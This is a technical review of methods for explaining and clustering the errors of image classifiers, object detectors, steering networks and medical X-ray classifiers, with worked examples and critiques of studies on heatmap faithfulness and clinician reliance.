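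They also used the simulator's settings to check whether the images in each cluster shared a cause of failure. If they did, some setting, such as head angle, should vary less within the cluster than among all failing images. The variance of at least one setting was at least 50% lower in every gaze and head-pose cluster, in 96% of landmark clusters and in 57% of open-or-closed-eye clusters. This test is lenient because any one of many settings could qualify (54 for the landmarks). A stricter test also required the setting's average to be close to a value likely to cause errors, such as the boundary between two gaze directions. About 87% of gaze clusters, 88% of head-pose clusters and 57% of open-or-closed-eye clusters passed. The two head-pose clusters that failed the stricter test showed faces with visible white teeth, which the training images lacked.

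Some gaze clusters contained eyes with a barely visible pupil, and others contained gazes close to a boundary between classes. In another cluster, the eyes looked at the middle centre, which was not one of the network's eight classes. More training images could help with the boundary cases, but the missing class required a new output. Viewing the cluster's images together made it fairly obvious that a class was missing, which a heatmap of a single image could not have shown.

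However, HUDD only analyzes failures, so a feature common among them is not necessarily a cause. If 20% of the failing images are dim, but so are 20% of all test images, dim light does not explain the errors. Engineers should also check how often the network succeeds on similar images.

### What the relevance scores add

HUDD uses the z+ rule in linear layers. Sixt and colleagues proved that this rule becomes class-insensitive after enough layers. Fahmy and colleagues did not test how this affects HUDD, so the consequences can only be inferred.

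The effect should be weaker if HUDD selects a layer close to the output. AlexNet's convolutional layers are further from the output, beneath three fully connected layers that each mix all their neurons. In a convolutional layer, almost any difference between two images would outweigh the difference between classes. If HUDD selects one, it probably groups images that activate the network in similar ways, whichever wrong class the network predicted.

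The "middle centre" cluster fits this account. It contained images that the network had assigned to different classes. Fahmy and colleagues reasonably count this as a success because the errors had the same cause. But class-insensitive scores would group these images too, so the cluster is not evidence that relevance captured why the network chose each class.

The clusters may still be useful, because the engineer has already selected the failing images and looks at those rather than the relevance scores. To identify an unsafe situation, it may be enough to know that the network fails when the pupil is hidden, without knowing why it predicted "top left" rather than "top centre". A simple test of the inference is to start the backward pass from a randomly chosen class and cluster again. If the clusters hardly change, the scores carry little information about the particular error.

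### SAFE: grouping without the failing network

If HUDD mostly groups similar-looking images, a different network's features might work just as well. Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues tried this in *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (2022), with a method called SAFE. It passes each failing image through VGG-16, trained on ImageNet, and reduces the resulting 512 features to 256. The DBSCAN clustering algorithm then finds regions where many images lie close together and leaves out isolated ones. SAFE doesn't use the failing network's internals, so it also works on networks that a company has bought and can't modify.

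On the three classifiers of simulated images, SAFE did at least as well as HUDD at producing clusters that pointed to a likely cause:

| Network's task | Clusters with a likely cause, SAFE | Same, HUDD | Expected causes found, SAFE | Same, HUDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 86% | 86% | 92% | 71% |
| Eyes open or closed | 100% | 57% | 64% | 50% |
| Head pose | 90% | 88% | 80% | 60% |

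The SAFE figures are medians over ten training runs, while HUDD was too slow to repeat. For the gaze network, extracting SAFE's features took about 3 minutes and 74 megabytes, compared with 65 minutes and 79 gigabytes for HUDD's relevance scores. Retraining with images selected by SAFE also gave higher accuracy on all six networks, by 0.10 to 3.94 points.

This comparison doesn't isolate the value of relevance scores, because SAFE also used a different clustering algorithm. SAFE wasn't always more informative, either. It typically found only two clusters among more than 800 eyeglasses errors, while HUDD found 14.

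Attaoui and colleagues also tested the assumption that five images per cluster are enough. They showed 19 doctoral students random images from clusters and asked what the images had in common. The students answered correctly 89% of the time with five images, 84% with ten and 74% with fifteen, though the differences were not statistically significant. The students chose from a list of possible answers, which is easier than thinking of the cause unaided, as an engineer must.

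### Causes that affect the whole image

*Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2023) is a larger comparison that varied the features and the clustering algorithm separately. It tested 99 combinations, called pipelines, on six networks. Three of the networks monitored drivers, one detected children left alone in a car, one predicted steering angles and one located other cars.

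To create failures with known causes, the researchers took images that the networks had handled correctly and altered them until the networks failed. They used noise, blur, darkness or a change of scale for every network, and for some they also added a mask, a hand, glasses or an unfamiliar object. They then mixed these images with unaltered images on which the networks had failed.

Each pipeline combined one of 11 sources of features, three ways of reducing their number (including leaving them as they were) and three clustering algorithms. The sources were:

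- four ImageNet networks, each used as it was or after further training on the task's own images
- an autoencoder, which is a network trained to compress images and rebuild them
- LRP scores for the pixels
- the relevance scores from the layer HUDD selected

A cluster's purity is the share of its images that have its most common planted cause. Median purity was 80% for pipelines that used the ImageNet networks unchanged and 65% for those that used relevance scores or autoencoders. One of the best pipelines combined VGG-16, DBSCAN and UMAP, which reduces each image's features to two numbers while keeping similar images close together. It averaged 94.3% purity, and for 96.7% of the planted causes it produced a cluster in which at least 90% of the images had that cause.

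Attaoui and colleagues suggest that relevance maps did worse because noise, blur, darkness and scaling affect every pixel, while the maps mainly highlight particular regions. If two faces are equally blurred, but one has a shadow over the mouth and the other over the eyes, their maps may differ enough to put the images in different clusters. An engineer would then see two groups of shadowed faces instead of one group of blurred faces.

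This probably explains part of the gap. In 24 of the 29 combinations of network and planted cause, the cause changed the whole image, so the comparison provides much less evidence about local causes such as a hand over the face. Relevance scores can sometimes isolate whole-image causes, however. For the gaze and car-position networks, all four planted causes affected the whole image, and HUDD's scores with UMAP and DBSCAN produced a nearly pure cluster for each. This is possible because HUDD scores channels as well as positions. For example, a channel that responds to fine edges may lose relevance in every blurred image, wherever the shadows fall.

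The pipelines with further training had much lower purity, and Attaoui and colleagues think their networks had lost general features that would have helped to recognise the planted causes. The same weakness may also explain HUDD's scores, which come from a network trained for one narrow task.

The size of the gap is also uncertain. In the paper's appendix, the nine pipelines that use HUDD's scores have an average purity of 49% to 63%, lower than the median reported for the group. For the three driver-monitoring networks, a summary gives 99% purity for HUDD's scores with UMAP and DBSCAN, but the corresponding appendix figures average about 66%. The summary and the appendix may be based on different sets of clusters.

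On failures that nobody had planted, the same HUDD pipeline had the highest purity, at 92%, compared with 87% for VGG-16 with UMAP and DBSCAN. The VGG-16 pipeline found all the expected causes, while the HUDD pipeline found 91%. Most of these causes were poses close to a boundary between classes, which relevance scores may capture more easily than blur or darkness.

Rare causes remain difficult to find, and they are also the least likely to show up in average accuracy. The VGG-16 pipeline found every planted cause that accounted for more than 18% of the failing images, but only 85% of the less common ones. No pipeline did well on causes that accounted for less than 5% of the failing images.

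Finding more causes also takes more work. The VGG-16 pipeline produced 174 clusters for 28 causes, about six for each. Attaoui and colleagues estimate that it saves 91% of the inspection effort, assuming that viewing a cluster as an animation takes no longer than viewing one image. If engineers instead look at five images per cluster, they might need to inspect up to 870 of about 2,000 images.

### From clusters to descriptions

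Engineers need a description of a cluster, even a pure one, before they can use it in a safety analysis. Attaoui and colleagues describe SEDE, a follow-up to HUDD that generates simulated images similar to those in each cluster. SEDE then learns rules for the simulator settings that produce these images, so it can describe a cluster of real photographs by, for example, a range of head angles.

More recent work often groups errors without relevance scores. *CAFD* (2026) estimates how many distinct faults cause a network's errors by clustering VGG-16 features, much as SAFE does. *What could go wrong?* (2024) selects sentences to describe clusters of difficult street scenes, and its descriptions include causes that affect the whole image, such as rain, fog and night. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) groups videos of car crashes and finds a category for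 impaired visibility, but the cars had human drivers, so the crashes were not failures of a vision network.

Engineers can check such a description with the procedure that Attaoui and colleagues used to plant causes of error. If darkness seems to cause the errors in a cluster, engineers can darken images that the network classifies correctly and count how many it then gets wrong.

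## Missed pedestrians and other object-detector errors

An image classifier computes a logit for every class, so an engineer can start a backward pass from the right class even when the network predicted the wrong one. An object detector outputs a variable-length list of boxes. If it misses a pedestrian, the list has no entry for that pedestrian, so there is no final detection to explain.

### From thousands of candidates to a short list

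Each entry on the list has a class, a confidence score and the four coordinates of a box. Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022), in *What's in the Black Box?*, describe how many common detectors produce it:

1. A convolutional network computes channels from the image, as in a classifier.
2. The detector lays a dense grid of candidate boxes over the channels. RetinaNet keeps them all, which means 163,206 candidates for a 640 by 480 image. Faster R-CNN first scores each candidate for how likely it is to contain any object at all, and keeps the best 1,000.
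3. One small network adjusts each candidate's coordinates, and another scores it for every class and for "background".
4. The detector discards candidates whose class scores are all below a confidence threshold.
5. Duplicate removal deletes any box that overlaps too much with a higher-scoring box of the same class.

The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the boxes around two pedestrians are equally tall and 100 pixels wide, and one is 30 pixels to the right of the other. The boxes share a width of 70 pixels and together cover a width of 130, so their IoU is 0.54. With the usual limit of 0.5, duplicate removal deletes the lower-scoring box, even though both are correct.

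A backward pass from a box's score runs through steps 3, 2 and 1, so it can't show why step 4 or 5 deleted a different box.

### Explaining one box

The engineer has to choose a box and then one of its numbers. Zhao and Chan (2023), in *ODAM*, start from either the class score or a single coordinate, such as the position of the box's right edge. Their heatmap is

H = ReLU(Σₖ Φ(∂Y/∂Aₖ) ∘ Aₖ)

where Y is the chosen number, Aₖ is a channel, ∘ multiplies cell by cell, and Φ slightly blurs the derivatives. Grad-CAM's averaging over the whole grid makes it highlight everyone in the picture, whichever person's box it is meant to explain.

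Zhao and Chan compared ODAM with Grad-CAM and with D-RISE, a version of RISE that measures how well detections on masked images match the original box and class:

| Test | Grad-CAM | D-RISE | ODAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (lower is better) | 92.8 | 73.4 | 72.7 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 36.8 | 43.4 | 50.3 |
| Highest-scoring pixel inside the object's box | 26.7% | 82.6% | 91.9% |
| Users could tell which person in a crowd the heatmap explained | 14.2% | 60.7% | 94.0% |

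ODAM took about 2 milliseconds per box, while D-RISE took about 3 minutes per image, but ODAM was barely better than D-RISE on the deletion test. The deletion and insertion tests included only objects that the detector had located very accurately, with an IoU above 0.9, so they provide little evidence about detector errors.

Zhao and Chan give examples of detector errors. One detector extended a surfboard's box too far to the right, and the heatmap for that edge highlighted a person's leg. Another labelled a person fixing a wheel as a motorcycle, and the heatmap highlighted parts of two motorcycles parked nearby. Both explanations are plausible, but Zhao and Chan did not test them by removing the leg or the motorcycles.

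One method uses heatmaps to improve duplicate removal. It keeps two overlapping boxes if their heatmaps are very different, since the boxes then probably belong to different people. It also retrains the detectors to make heatmaps of different people more distinct. The share of heavily overlapping people found in crowd photographs rose from 61.6% to 75.1% for one detector and from 64.2% to 68.2% for another. This is a practical use of heatmaps to reduce missed pedestrians, but it requires changing the detector.

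### Where the missed object was lost

Miller and colleagues traced missed objects in COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, to the detection step where they were lost. They used a confidence threshold of 0.3 and counted a box as well placed if its IoU with the object was at least 0.5.

| What happened to the missed object | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|
| No candidate was well placed | 20.0% | 5.9% |
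| Adjusting the coordinates moved the box off the object | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| Every well-placed box scored as background | 58.2% | 77.9% |
| A well-placed box scored as a different class | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| Duplicate removal deleted a correct box | 7.1% | 6.6% |

Faster R-CNN had a well-placed box but discarded or mislabelled it in 77.5% of its misses, and RetinaNet did so in 94%. The proportions depend on the setting. In images from robots exploring underground, 83% to 95% of misses occurred because the detector scored the object as background, whereas detectors mostly mistook objects seen from unusual angles for other classes.

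Suppose a detector has a threshold of 0.25 and gives a pedestrian's box a score of 0.18. The engineer can lower the threshold to recover the box, then start a backward pass from its "person" logit. Many detectors turn this logit z into a score with 1/(1 + exp(−z)), so 0.18 corresponds to a logit of about −1.5 and the threshold to about −1.1. Imagine that the logit is the sum of these contributions:

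| Legs | Torso | Lamp post beside the pedestrian | Constant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.9 | −0.8 | −2.8 | −1.5 |

Without the lamp post's contribution, the logit would be −0.7 and the score 0.33, so the detector would report the pedestrian. But the ReLU in ODAM's formula replaces negative totals with zero, so the heatmap would highlight the legs and torso and leave the lamp post dark, even though the lamp post caused the miss. Omitting the ReLU is better for a missed object because it keeps the negative scores.

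If no candidate overlaps the pedestrian well enough, the engineer has no "person" score to backpropagate from. In Faster R-CNN, the engineer could go back to step 2 and explain why a grid box near the pedestrian got a low score for containing an object. This explanation would be incomplete, because whether the box made the top 1,000 also depended on the other boxes' scores. The engineer could easily produce a heatmap for the nearest detected car, but it wouldn't explain why the detector missed the pedestrian.

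Duplicate removal can delete a correct box that has a high score and a sensible heatmap. The miss then happens because a higher-scoring box displaced the correct one. Engineers should therefore find out which step lost the object before they compute a heatmap.

### A test on missed objects

In *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2024) tested heatmaps directly on errors made by Grounding DINO, a detector that looks for objects named in a text prompt. They used the true box and class as the target, and scored every candidate, including weak ones, by its IoU with the true box times its confidence in the true class. They then revealed the image region by region in the order given by each heatmap, and counted how often the detector found the object at any point.

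| Method | Missed objects recovered | Misclassified objects corrected |
|---|---|---|
| ODAM | 13.8% | 33.0% |
| Grad-CAM | 16.4% | 38.4% |
| SSGrad-CAM++ | 16.4% | 33.5% |
| D-RISE | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| Chen and colleagues' search over regions | 41.3% | 69.7% |

*A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) explains that SSGrad-CAM++ is a detector version of Grad-CAM++. A faster search by Gu and colleagues later recovered 44.4% of the missed objects.

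All three gradient methods did worse than random masking, and ODAM lost its advantage over Grad-CAM. Chen and colleagues blame the way Grounding DINO mixes text with image features, which affects the gradients. The gradient methods may therefore do better on ordinary detectors. The searches also have the same built-in advantage they had in the earlier test on CLIP.

Hiding part of the picture recovered over 40% of the missed objects. In those cases, the remaining pixels contained enough evidence for detection, and something in the hidden part may have interfered. But partly hidden images can also produce the right output through unusual pathways in the network, as Zhang and McMillan showed for classifiers. Removing only the suspected distraction from the full photograph would better test whether it interfered.

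### Heatmaps for steering networks

Some driving networks don't output boxes at all. NVIDIA's PilotNet takes a camera image and outputs one number, the inverse of the car's turning radius. To explain it, engineers used VisualBackProp, which Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning*, describe as follows:

1. Average the channels of each convolutional layer into a single map.
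2. Enlarge the deepest map to the size of the map before it, using a convolution in reverse with every weight set to 1.
3. Multiply the two maps cell by cell.
4. Repeat until the map is the size of the image, then rescale it to run from 0 to 1.

Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016) designed *VisualBackProp* as a debugging tool that could run in a moving car. Its backward pass uses activations but no derivatives or trained weights, and it needs less computation than a forward pass. They define a pixel's true contribution as its value times a sum over all paths through the convolutional layers, where each connection on a path contributes a factor of aw/(a + b), with a the activation, w the weight and b the bias. VisualBackProp replaces this factor with a alone, which also discards the sign of the weight, so a connection that suppresses a later unit counts the same as one that excites it.

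The method also leaves out the three fully connected layers that turn PilotNet's features into a steering command, so the heatmap can show where the convolutional layers were active but not why the car turned left instead of right. For example, reversing the sign of the final output would make the car steer the opposite way without changing the heatmap.

The 2017 paper includes a useful test on 200 images, in which the researchers expanded the highlighted regions by 30 pixels and shifted them sideways. The steering output changed nearly as much as when they shifted the whole image, and much less when they shifted only the background, so the highlighted regions strongly influenced steering. However, the researchers did not shift other regions of equal size for comparison, and they reported the median change across the images, which can hide the few on which the network steers badly.

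### Why weak detections look well explained

*Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (Florez-Zela, 2026) audited explanations of 300 pedestrian detections by YOLOv8s from each of two driving datasets, PIE and JAAD. It tested D-RISE, which masks the image, and EigenCAM, which extracts the main pattern from a layer's activations. Neither uses gradients, so the results are not direct evidence about gradient-based methods such as ODAM or Grad-CAM.

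For each pedestrian, Florez-Zela cropped the image around the box and computed a deletion curve for the detector's response, defined as IoU times confidence. For D-RISE heatmaps, the area under this curve had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the response before any deletion (0.70 on PIE and 0.82 on JAAD). A lower area is supposed to mean a more faithful heatmap, so weaker detections tended to appear better explained.

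This mostly results from how the measure works. Suppose that for two pedestrians, the response during deletion averages a quarter of its starting value. If the responses start at 0.8 and 0.2, the areas are 0.20 and 0.05. The weak detection gets a score four times as good, although both heatmaps reduced the response by the same proportion. Dividing by the starting value would correct this, but the result becomes unstable when that value is close to zero. EigenCAM's scores had a similar correlation, 0.74, so the problem probably affects deletion tests of gradient heatmaps too.

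Florez-Zela then compared the datasets at matched detection strengths. For starting responses between 0.2 and 0.8, D-RISE's areas were still 0.034 to 0.048 higher on PIE, which suggests its heatmaps were less faithful there. Differences in pedestrian size, occlusion or lighting might explain some of this gap. EigenCAM showed no statistically significant gap at any strength.

The audit counts a pedestrian as detected if a well-placed box scored at least 0.001. The least confident third of the JAAD detections scored at most about 0.164, so a detector with a threshold of 0.25 would have missed them all. The audit excludes pedestrians with no such box, who made up 27% of the 6,000 checked in PIE and 21% of the 6,000 checked in JAAD. It therefore provides no evidence about these misses, which are the hardest to explain.

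### Dark heatmaps on missed fire trucks

In *FireRescue*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained detectors to find fire trucks, firefighters, flames and smoke in drone images. Their modified detector found 65.7% of the objects, compared with 62.6% for the standard version. They computed Grad-CAM heatmaps for difficult images in which the standard version had missed trucks. The heatmaps showed almost no activation on the missed trucks, and the researchers concluded that they "clearly reveal the reason for its missed detections".

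A Grad-CAM heatmap may show only that the detector missed a truck. Suppose a channel responds to truck features with activation a, and the truck score at each position is 2a − 3. A truck with a = 4 scores 5, and a truck with a = 1 scores −1, so the detector misses it. If Grad-CAM starts from the sum of these scores, the derivative is 2 everywhere and the heatmap values are 8 and 2. The missed truck is darker because its activation is low, which is also why its score is low. An engineer still doesn't know whether the activation is low because of smoke, the truck's small size or a lack of similar trucks in the training data.

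Xu and colleagues also don't specify which output they propagated. If it was the score of a truck the detector found, the heatmap would show how strongly the missed trucks activated the same channels, not what determined the missed trucks' scores. For a vehicle mislabelled as a fire truck, they interpret a mixture of red and green in the heatmap as a conflict between channels for different classes, but on their colour scale, deeper red just means a higher score.

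An attribution map can highlight an object that the network missed. *Missed Detections and False Alarms in a CNN Technosignature Detector* (2026) examined a network that searches radio telescope data for signs of extraterrestrial technology. For one type of missed signal, the Grad-CAM map highlighted the signal's track. Adding signals that the network detected changed the map 2.9 times as much as adding ones it missed, but according to the paper, this is partly because the comparison used the highest-scoring detections and lowest-scoring misses. The same caution applies to fire trucks chosen because one detector missed them.

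The radio study also erased the highlighted regions. In 10 of 12 missed signals of this type, this raised the detection score more than erasing random regions did. The network had responded to the highlighted regions, but they seem to have lowered the detection score. A direct test for the fire trucks would be to enlarge a missed truck or add smoke over a detected one and see whether the detector's output changes.

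### Predicting misses without heatmaps

A car on the road has no ground-truth labels to check its detections against, so it needs another way to tell when it may have missed a pedestrian. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, trained a monitor to compare a YOLOv8 detector's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network. If the two sets of features don't match, the monitor rejects the image as unsafe.

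At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the images that the monitor accepted, compared with 64.3% in all images. The monitor flags images in which the detector probably missed someone, but doesn't find the missed people. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random unsafe image as riskier than a random safe one, was 92.9%. Methods that only detect unfamiliar images scored 52% to 54%, close to chance.

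The monitor was less useful on unfamiliar kinds of image. It raised the share of people found from 66.1% to 71.4% in rain, snow and fog, and from 29.1% to 34.2% over six unfamiliar types, including cartoons and sketches. The paper's conclusion gives 85% for both familiar and unfamiliar images, which its results contradict.

Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, use only the detector's own features, from four layers, to predict whether a driving image contains at least one missed object:

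| Dataset and detector | AUROC, LFA | AUROC, best alternative | Images with misses that LFA failed to flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, DETR | 0.912 | 0.891 | 21.0% |
| KITTI, Faster R-CNN | 0.842 | 0.793 | 19.9% |
| BDD100K, DETR | 0.805 | 0.798 | 13.2% |
| BDD100K, Faster R-CNN | 0.716 | 0.701 | 3.1% |

The last column depends on how readily the monitor raises an alarm, since a monitor that flagged every image would score 0%. LFA had its lowest AUROC on BDD100K with Faster R-CNN, so the 3.1% there doesn't mean it worked best in that setting. With DETR on KITTI, a simpler method that used only the last layer failed to flag just 6.0% of images with misses, despite its lower AUROC.

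Neither monitor explains why the detector missed an object. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, instead learn readable rules that link errors to conditions such as weather, road type, time of day and image contrast. These rules can identify a cause that affects the whole image, such as low contrast, and still apply when the detector has no candidate box for the pedestrian.

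## Errors in medical image classifiers

A classifier trained to detect pneumothorax, which is air trapped between a lung and the chest wall, outputs a probability but no location. Training a network to outline the air requires scans that doctors have already outlined, which are expensive, so developers often show clinicians a heatmap from the classifier instead. Researchers can compare the heatmap with a radiologist's outline on the same scan, but interpreting a mismatch is harder, especially when the classifier is wrong.

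### Heatmaps and radiologists' outlines

The CheXlocalize study tested seven methods, including Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and LRP, on ten findings in its dataset of chest X-rays. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others outlined the same findings to provide a human benchmark. The study turned each heatmap into a region by keeping the pixels above a threshold, then measured the region's IoU with the reference. It also checked whether the highest-scoring pixel fell inside the reference outline, and did the same for a single point chosen by the benchmark radiologists.

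Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 generally did best, but its IoU was 24.0% lower than the radiologists' on average, and its highest-scoring pixel fell inside the outline 29.4% less often than the point they chose. The gaps were largest for lung lesions, at 76.2% for IoU and 65.9% for the highest-scoring pixel. The classifier detected support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, very accurately (AUROC 0.969), but the highest-scoring pixel lay on the device in only 35.5% of cases.

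Grad-CAM had a significantly higher IoU than the radiologists on consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid) and atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue). Radiologists disagree about where these findings end, which makes their IoU easier to exceed. In an earlier analysis by the same team, the benchmark radiologists' IoU with the reference was 0.122 for atelectasis, compared with 0.145 for Grad-CAM. For an enlarged heart, which has a clear border, the radiologists' IoU was 0.712 and Grad-CAM's was 0.275.

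Heatmaps fitted small, elongated or irregular findings worst, partly because Grad-CAM's grid is coarse. The paper describes a grid of 14 by 14 cells stretched over an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell is about 143 pixels across. If a round nodule 100 pixels wide lies inside one cell and the heatmap highlights exactly that cell, the IoU is only 0.38. A small lesion can therefore score low even when the classifier used it and the heatmap highlights the right cell.

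The main comparison excluded X-rays on which the network missed the finding, so it provides little evidence about missed diagnoses. This exclusion may partly explain why its lung-lesion gap differs from the 93.6% reported in the earlier analysis.

The team also found that heatmaps overlapped more with the outlines when the classifier was more confident, and suggested that the heatmaps may be safer to use in those cases. Some of this correlation is automatic, because a missed finding has a low probability and no heatmap region, and a false alarm has no reference outline, so both have an IoU of zero. The team also considered only correctly reported findings and checked whether the heatmap's highest-scoring pixel fell inside the outline. Confidence was related to this for four of the ten findings.

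### An outline that ignores the patient

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, added a useful control. They averaged the doctors' outlines over all the training and validation images and used the result as the "heatmap" for every new patient. They measured how precisely each map picked out the diseased pixels as the threshold for highlighting fell, on a scale where 1 is perfect:

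| Map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst of eight heatmap methods (smoothed Integrated Gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Same average outline for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best of eight heatmap methods (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI, which groups Integrated Gradients scores into regions, was the only method that located disease significantly better than the average outline did. A heatmap can therefore look reasonable on chest X-rays just by highlighting where pneumonia usually occurs. On the pneumonia images, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop located the disease no better in a trained network than in one with random weights.

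XRAI's heatmaps looked best to a radiologist and were also the most repeatable. On pneumothorax, its heatmaps from two separately trained copies of a network had a structural similarity of 0.643, compared with 0.176 for SmoothGrad. But XRAI failed the weight-randomisation test on both diseases, which put it among the methods whose dependence on the trained weights was most doubtful.

Guided Backprop passed the randomisation test on both diseases, although it had failed in 2018. This may be because of the pass mark, which Arun and colleagues set by requiring randomisation to change a heatmap at least as much as switching to another patient did. Chest X-rays look much alike, and Guided Backprop largely reproduces the image, so its heatmaps for different patients are probably similar too. If so, a modest change after randomisation would be enough to pass.

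Which methods passed also varied by body part. *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations* (2024) applied similar criteria to X-rays of the arm and hand and found the maps untrustworthy. In another test on upper-limb X-rays, only plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and its smoothed version passed the randomisation check, though all three had failed on pneumothorax. No method met all the criteria in that test either. A hospital can't assume that a method validated on one kind of X-ray will work on another.

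### Two explanations for a mismatch

When a heatmap misses the radiologist's outline, either the heatmap is unfaithful or the network used evidence outside the outline. Pneumothorax provides a realistic example of the second case. Doctors treat it by inserting a chest tube, so many training X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" also show a tube. Suppose a network's logit is the sum of these contributions:

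| Chest tube | Pocket of air | Constant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.5 | −1.0 | 2.0 |

A faithful heatmap puts five-sixths of its positive score on the tube, so it overlaps badly with an outline of the air. The heatmap is correct, and the mismatch reveals a defect in the network. Removing the tube lowers the logit to −0.5 and reverses the diagnosis, while removing the air leaves it at 1.5. An untreated patient with the same pocket of air but no tube also gets a logit of −0.5, so the network misses the disease. This error is more dangerous, and the missing tube can't appear in the heatmap, just as the missing red square couldn't.

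Editing both regions separately can help distinguish the two explanations:

| Replacing the highlighted region | Replacing the radiologist's region | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the output | Hardly changes it | The network relies on other evidence, and the heatmap found it |
| Hardly changes the output | Changes it | The heatmap is misleading |
| Changes the output | Changes it | The network uses both, and the heatmap is incomplete |
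| Hardly changes the output | Hardly changes it | Either region may be enough alone, or the evidence is spread out |

In the last case, the next step is to replace both regions together. These edits need the same precautions as other removal tests, including control regions of equal size. A false alarm has no diseased region to outline, so only the first edit is possible. For a missed disease, the engineer should track the logit rather than the probability, which is already low and may barely move.

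In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues altered chest X-rays in ways that experts found hard to notice. The alterations lowered a commercial prototype's AUROC by 8.6% without affecting its heatmaps, so a radiologist comparing the heatmaps would not have been able to tell that the prototype had become less accurate.

Many mismatches between attribution maps and lesions remain ambiguous because nobody tested whether the network relied on the lesions. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist judged 150 Grad-CAM maps of a network that reads 3D scans. Only 37 highlighted the slice containing the lesion, and none pointed to the lesion's core. The attention maps of a transformer did better, but they came from a different network, so the improvement could reflect either a better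 explanation method or a network that relied more on the lesions.

### Shortcuts in COVID-19 classifiers

Early in the pandemic, many developers trained COVID-19 classifiers on positive X-rays from one collection and negative X-rays from another, so any consistent difference between the collections predicted the label. In 2021, researchers audited this approach by training networks on two such datasets and testing each network on the other dataset. The AUROC fell from 0.992 to 0.76 for one network and from 0.995 to 0.70 for the other. Guessing gives 0.5, so the first network lost about half of its advantage over guessing and the second lost about 60%. All ten network designs they tested showed such a drop.

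This test revealed a problem without any heatmaps, but it didn't identify the cause. The researchers therefore computed heatmaps with Expected Gradients, a relative of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines. The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the letters that mark a patient's left or right side, the image corners, or the shoulders. As a second method, the researchers trained networks to turn positive X-rays into convincing negative ones and vice versa. These networks altered the lungs, but also the side markers and the image borders.

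The researchers then swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The negative X-ray's logit rose from −13.86 to −0.01, raising its predicted probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to 50%. The positive X-ray's logit fell from 10.00 to 4.37, but its predicted probability was still about 99%. Both changes were significantly larger than those from swapping random patches of the same size. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of a negative X-ray also raised the logit more than random patches did, and the pattern held in a random sample of X-rays.

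The heatmaps mainly helped the researchers choose where to edit the X-rays. The test on other hospitals' data showed that the networks generalised badly, and the edits showed that the markers affected the output. The heatmaps were less useful for shortcuts spread over the whole image, such as the patient's sex or whether the X-rays had passed through the body from front or back. The researchers retrained the same networks to predict these features, to check whether they were available as shortcuts. The networks predicted them accurately, even on the other dataset, which makes it plausible but not certain that the COVID-19 classifiers used them.

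Removing a highlighted shortcut did not repair the networks either. Cropping the markers out of the X-rays and retraining did not improve performance on the other dataset, probably because the networks relied on other shortcuts. Better data helped more. A network trained on about a twentieth as many images, with positive and negative X-rays from the same hospitals and period, reached an AUROC of 0.80 on outside data, compared with 0.70 before.

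A classifier can perform well at another hospital and still rely on a shortcut, because the shortcut may work there too. In both datasets, for example, men made up a larger share of the positive cases. A few heatmaps are not enough to rule out shortcuts. The developers of COVID-Net, one of the best-known of these classifiers, audited it with a heatmap method and published three examples, which showed no sign of shortcuts.

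### How clinicians respond

Clinicians tend to like heatmaps, but measurements of diagnostic accuracy are less favourable. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a 2026 systematic review, describes a study in which 97 participants from several specialties rated Grad-CAM explanations as understandable and trustworthy. In another study from the review, 35 neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the network's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a SmoothGrad heatmap. The review concludes that the heatmap did not improve accuracy. Of the decisions the surgeons changed because of the explanations, 31% changed for the worse.

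The more important question for failures is what happens when the advice is wrong. In a 2024 experiment, 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each diagnosed eight chest X-rays with help from a simulated AI system. Its advice was correct for six cases and wrong for two, assigned at random. One group saw a box around the supposed evidence, and the other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease:

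| Explanation | Accuracy with correct advice | Accuracy with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Box on the patient's X-ray | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| Typical X-ray for comparison | 85.3% | 26.1% |

Physicians shown boxes made better diagnoses when the advice was correct. When it was wrong, the difference between the groups was small and not statistically significant, but the researchers caution that they may have had too few such cases to detect an effect. Physicians shown boxes also accepted advice faster, whether or not it was right, but didn't rate it as significantly more useful.

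Radiologists drew the boxes, so the experiment tests how physicians respond to a convincing mark, not how gradient scores perform. An unfaithful but plausible heatmap provides the same kind of mark. No group received advice without an explanation, so the results can't show how much the boxes added to reliance on the advice.

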